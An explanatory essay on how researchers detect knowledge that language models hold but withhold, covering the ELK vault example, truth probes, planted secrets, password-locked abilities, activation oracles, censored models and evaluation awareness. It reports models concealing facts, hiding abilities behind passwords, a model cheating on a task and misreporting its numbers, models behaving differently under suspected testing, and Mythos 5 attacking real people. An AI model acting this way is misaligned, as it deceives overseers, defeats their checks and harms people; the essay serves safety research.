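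K3.1 Pro is a poor example of information being absent from the weights, partly because of how it was trained. According to Moonshot's announcement on Kimi, it is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had already learned. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company filtered two later stages of training and kept the general coding tasks in both. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the first training document onward.

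Exploiting a flaw is also a skill. A model that understands programs well can often work out how one might fail, even if it has never read about that kind of attack, just as a model that can add can do sums it has never seen. Nobody can work out Mira Holt's birthplace this way, or the result of a laboratory experiment that the training text never mentioned. Filtering should therefore protect better against the spread of particular facts than against abilities that follow from general competence.

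The scores don't show why K3.1 Pro lost 9.5 points. The model may lack specific knowledge that it would have to learn, or it may already be able to do the tasks it failed but seldom take the right approach. The excess description length of the missing ability would be large in the first case and small in the second.

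## Finding what a model knows and withholds

Training can also make a model withhold information stored in its weights. A company could fine-tune a model to answer that it doesn't know where Mira Holt was born, even though it still uses her birthplace to plan her train journey home. A tester who asks this model where she was born gets a false answer and may have no independent way to check it.

### The guarded diamond

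*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, presents the best-known version of the problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after any series of actions, and another part chooses actions whose predicted pictures look good to the owner. If one series of actions lets a thief take the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the camera, the predicted picture will still show the diamond in place. But to predict that picture correctly, the system probably had to work out that somebody would cover the camera, so its activations may contain information that the picture leaves out.

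To extract this information, the owner could train a reporter, another network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The owner has to train it on cases where people can check the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. An honest reporter answers according to what the predictor's activations indicate about the diamond, while an imitator predicts what a person would believe after looking at the camera picture and gives that as its answer.

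| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and covers the camera with a photograph | The diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters match the labels exactly on cases like the top two, so training can't favour either, however many such cases the owner collects. If cases like the last one get into the training data, the owner will mislabel them "yes", which rewards the imitator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin toss, since nothing in training favours the truth over what the questioner believes.

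Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't think a preference for simple networks can be relied on to select the honest reporter. The honest reporter might be simpler, because it only has to read off what the predictor has already computed. But the predictor may represent the vault in terms that have no easy counterpart in human concepts like "diamond", and translating them could require a more complex network than imitating a person would.

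Ordinary chatbots have a similar problem. If human raters mistakenly believe that Mira Holt was born in Helsinki, they reward a model for saying so, even if its activations indicate that she was born in Turku.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without human labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They give the model a question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and record the activations $h^+$ and $h^-$. They subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" activation, and do the same for "no", so that a probe can't succeed just by noticing which word came last. They then train a probe $p$, which turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, to minimise

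$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(h_i^+)-(1-p(h_i^-))\big]^2+\min\big\{p(h_i^+),\,p(h_i^-)\big\}^2\Big)$$

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The other term rewards confidence. Without it, a probe that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly consistent and useless. For "Was Mira Holt born in Turku?", some possible results are:

| Probe on "yes" | Probe on "no" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
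|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows contain opposite statements about Turku but have the same score, so the tester still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". This choice takes one bit for the whole set of questions. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

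Farquhar, Varma and colleagues objected in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that truth is only one of many properties with this structure. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, let $c(q)=1$ if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe that returns $c(q)$ on the "yes" version and $1-c(q)$ on the "no" version is perfectly consistent, and its confidence term is 0 because one of the two numbers is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though it detects only whether the question contains a z.

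The proof allows any probe, whereas a linear probe can follow only properties that the activations represent linearly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. When they added "banana" to some film reviews and "shed" to others at random, the probe often learned to detect which word had been added instead of whether the review was good or bad. When the text mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the film, the probe tended to follow her opinion. The imitator in the vault example poses the same problem, because what a person believes can be just as consistent as what is true.

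Later researchers have mostly kept the paired statements but gone back to using labels. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually still found the correct answer, particularly on the middle layers. The best method, an ordinary supervised probe trained on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent of the gap in ranking score between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than any in its training. The second figure matters most for the vault, where people can label only the easy cases. These results are encouraging, but a single name switched the models' errors on and off, and a model that had learned to deceive in some other way might not represent the truth so separately.

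### Three kinds of planted secret

Researchers who plant a secret know whether a search has found it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* did this in three settings:

| Setting | What the model has | How it uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word, such as "gold" | Gives hints so that the user can guess the word |
| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as "reply in Polish" | Decodes the instruction and obeys it |
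| User gender | The user's gender | Gives advice that suits a man or a woman |

In each case the researchers also trained the model not to reveal the secret. The word and the gender never appeared in the training text, so the model had to infer them from the examples. On tasks that required the secret, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original models with the secret in the prompt. The information therefore affects what these models do, unlike the archive in the last bits of Llama 2's weights.

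A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various methods. The most successful started the model's reply for it, or had it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy seems to apply less. When the auditor asked directly about the secret, these methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the side constraint and the user's gender. They did poorly on Taboo, where fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word, but worked noticeably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

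An auditor who knows only that the secret is the user's gender will guess right half the time and lacks 1 bit of information. At 90 per cent accuracy, at most 0.47 bits are still missing, so the method has recovered at least 0.53 bits. If the tester uses the same opening words for the male and female versions of the model, those words can't have supplied any of that information. The side constraint, by contrast, is in the prompt, so recovering it shows what the model is doing with its input. The weights contribute only the ability to decode the instruction and the tendency to hide it.

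Methods that read the activations also helped, though less. One, the logit lens, treats the activations of a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and lists the words they would make most likely. The researchers also applied these methods to the original models, which had never learned the secrets. There the auditor did no better than without the methods, except on the side constraint, because the original model could already decode some of the instructions. This control lets the researchers attribute the secrets to the fine-tuned weights. The methods did worst on direct questions, probably because a model can refuse such a question without activating its knowledge of the secret, which leaves little to find in the activations.

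The way researchers plant a secret in a model can make it easy to find. An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results for these methods on Taboo, but nearly all the fine-tuning data in that version concerned the secret, which pushed the activations towards it on every input. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, most of the advantage disappeared.

### Abilities behind a password

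In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid whole abilities instead of single facts. They trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Anyone with the password can measure the model's full ability and compare it with what a tester elicits without the password.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows under ordinary questioning and what it shows under the best method of drawing out its knowledge. Suppose a password-locked model scores 30 per cent on a test when asked normally, 55 with carefully written prompts, 70 after fine-tuning and 75 with the password. The true gap is 45 points, but a tester who tries only prompts will report 25, and one who also tries fine-tuning will report 40. Nobody has such a password for a commercial model, so the tester can't tell how much of the gap remains unmeasured.

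On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone brought out the hidden ability, but steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, did not. Hofstätter and colleagues also made locked models that were harder to unlock, using circuit breaking, the safeguard that disrupts activations on unwanted topics. When these models had to write programs, only fine-tuning recovered the ability. A program requires hundreds of correct tokens in a row, which may give the disruption more chances to spoil it than a one-letter answer does. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester can do it.

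Fine-tuning can also supply the model with more new information than any other method. A random 20-character password carries about 130 bits and contains no programming knowledge, so nearly everything a model does after receiving it comes from the weights. Fine-tuning on a few thousand solved programming problems, however, could teach the model something new. To tell whether the model learned an ability from those problems or already had it, the tester needs the excess description length or a comparison with a model that never had the ability.

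The type of fine-tuning also matters. Reinforcement learning may have no effect on a model that never attempts the task properly, just as it failed to teach Tan and colleagues' model the planted numbers. A tester may then have to use supervised fine-tuning instead.

### Asking another model about the activations

A probe answers one question, the one it was built for. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations in ordinary words. They start with a copy of the model they want to study and give it an adapter. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder they add an activation $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activation $h$:

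$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The fraction rescales $v$ to the same length as $h$, so activations from different layers have a similar strength. The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a chatbot has received, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to give the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

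Karvonen and colleagues then tested their oracles on the secret-keeping models. On Taboo, which had 20 models with a different word each, the oracle named the right word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method based on activations. On the side constraint, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52. Always giving the same word would be right for at most one of the 20 Taboo models, or 5 per cent, so that can't explain the oracle's 21 per cent.

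An oracle can answer from its own weights, so a correct answer does not by itself show that the activations contained the information. In the secret-keeping tests, the oracle's weights could not have contained the secrets, because Karvonen and colleagues built it from the original model and never trained it on activations from the fine-tuned ones. Mira Holt's birthplace would be harder to test. If the activations reveal only that the text is about her, an oracle made from the same model might still produce "Turku" from its own weights. A tester could check for this by giving the oracle her name in plain text instead of the activations and seeing whether it does equally well.

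Oracles also make things up. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a remedy from other recent work, which is to sample several answers and keep only those on which enough samples agree. This should remove random inventions, but not errors that an oracle makes every time. An oracle can also fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the presence of a concept from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts.

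### Censored models

Models from Chinese companies are closer to a natural case. They learned about politically sensitive events from ordinary training text, and their developers later trained them not to discuss those events truthfully. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, wrote 90 test questions on 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They used answers from an uncensored OpenAI model to compile more than 1,500 facts that a truthful answer might mention.

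Researchers asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models each question ten times, and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. Ordinary questioning recovered 26 per cent of the facts from the smaller model. After that model was fine-tuned on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, questioning recovered 73 per cent. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must have stored them or been able to work them out. Some would be easy to guess. One question is about symbols that people use to remember Tiananmen Square, and a model trained on no text about the protests might well suggest candles. Applying the same fine-tuning to a model trained on no text about any of these events would show how much of the 73 per cent could be guessed.

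Casademunt and colleagues also favored questions that a model sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, so their figures don't measure how much these models conceal in total.

Many of the methods seem to work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty. Putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt helped a great deal, but random conversations also helped, as did prompts without the usual chat format and fine-tuning on ordinary chat data. Prompting methods that worked on the Qwen3 models also worked on three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method removed all the false statements.

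When the researchers showed a censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, the model judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking the models to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes also worked, even though the researchers had trained them on pairs that never mentioned China. Each pair had the same true sentence, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. This is good evidence that the models' activations distinguish truth from falsehood on the topics the models were trained to lie about.

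### From planted secrets to a model's own

The censored models give a rough test of whether methods that work on planted secrets also work on other kinds, with mixed results. Writing the start of the model's reply for it worked in both studies. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation was among the best methods for planted secrets, but on the censored models it produced less honest answers than ordinary questioning.

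A secret that a model acquires on its own may be harder to find than a planted one. The planted secrets came from one short round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays suggests that models may store facts from fine-tuning more superficially than facts from their original training. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* warns that secrets which arise over a long, many-stage training process may be more spread out. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for. A tester with a commercial model would first have to think of asking about the user's gender, and identifying that question may take many more bits of information than the answer contains.

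Models also keep using planted secrets. A Taboo model, for example, uses its secret word to give hints, so the word must affect the activations in most conversations. But a fact that a model rarely uses, such as a private telephone number, may not affect them until someone asks exactly the right question.

Developers chose what the censored models should hide, and nobody trained the models to want to keep those secrets. A model that concealed something for its own reasons would go a step further, and something like this already happens on a small scale. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative tests in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 wrote programs that cheated on a task and then misreported the numbers it had used in them. A careful reader could catch this by comparing the report with the program, but if a fact exists only in the weights,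 the reader has nothing to compare the model's report with.

### Models that suspect a test

A model might also reveal less because it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

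The 96 per cent figure measures suspicion, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes awareness of a test from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. By Anthropic's scoring, Mythos 5.2's internal states connected the thought of a test to a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices would otherwise have been better or worse, or by how much.

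To find out whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, a tester has to vary the suspicion while keeping the task the same. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with agents that run into warnings or restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to test improved its results substantially, and telling it the wrong objective made them worse. All six models they studied also did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test.

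The tests of Fable 5.2 seem to contradict this at first. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating from 34 per cent of attempts to 7 per cent. The same line made hardly any difference for Fable 5.1, the earlier version (57 per cent against 53). But the line also gives a clue to what the benchmark measures, so Fable 5.2 may have been responding to the objective, as Hsu and Arnesen's agents did. Fable 5.2 may also be more sensitive to tests than Fable 5.1.

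Researchers can also edit a model's activations to change how strongly it suspects a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed activation features that respond to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Because the researchers changed only the activations, this is stronger evidence that suspicion was improving the model's behaviour than any count of how often it mentioned a test. However, suppressing those features could also have had other effects.

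More realistic tests might avoid the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants at an AI company, and the models did little better than chance at telling the tests from real use. But in other UK AISI tests, every model, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI has a new model continue real past conversations, with the users' identities removed.

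What a model says it suspects can also differ from what it has worked out. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In Elga and Rayo's terms, its access table contained this information in the row for answering questions but apparently not in the row for choosing actions. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

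A model that answers worse when it suspects a test is the worrying case for anyone looking for hidden knowledge. During the conversation, its knowledge would resemble what philosophers call a finkish disposition, which disappears under the conditions that would normally reveal it. Asking more questions of the same kind would only produce more wrong answers. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers to other questions is more likely to reveal what it knows.

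### When a search finds nothing

If a tester tries every method described here and the model never outputs the secret, the model may not contain it, or it may output the secret only when given a password. No one could guess a random 20-character password, but someone who has it can get the secret in a second.

How much a failed search should count depends on how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find. Let $s$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has the secret, and $d$ the probability that the search would find it. If the search never reports a secret that isn't there, then after a failure

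$$P(\text{secret} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{s(1-d)}{s(1-d) + (1-s)}$$

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is withholding a secret. If a search that finds 90 per cent of secrets turns up nothing, that chance falls to about 9 per cent, but if the search finds only 20 per cent of secrets, it falls to about 44 per cent. Activation oracles found the Taboo word about 21 per cent of the time, so an oracle's failure to name a word would be weak evidence that there is none.

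A tester can estimate $d$ by planting similar secrets in some copies of a model and giving investigators a mix of copies with and without secrets, without telling them which are which. If the investigators find all 30 of 30 planted secrets, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the search finds at least about 90 per cent of secrets planted that way. The copies without secrets show the investigators' false alarm rate. The estimate applies only to planted secrets, and $d$ is probably lower for something the model learned and hides without being trained to hide it. Varying how the secrets are planted would give some idea of how much lower, especially if some are planted through long training on ordinary text and some of the models are trained to evade the investigators' methods.

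Failure to find knowledge is also stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the methods used would fail for different reasons. A model may refuse ten rewordings of a question for the same reason, but a single trick is less likely to defeat questioning, a probe and fine-tuning. Hidden knowledge normally comes back quickly with fine-tuning, so if the model learns the missing subject no faster than a model that never had the knowledge, it is harder to argue that the knowledge is still there.

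The best evidence so far that a model lacks certain knowledge comes from researchers who controlled its training data. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, filtered the biology out of their models' training text. An outside tester usually has only the finished model, and would need the company to open its training data to get similar evidence.
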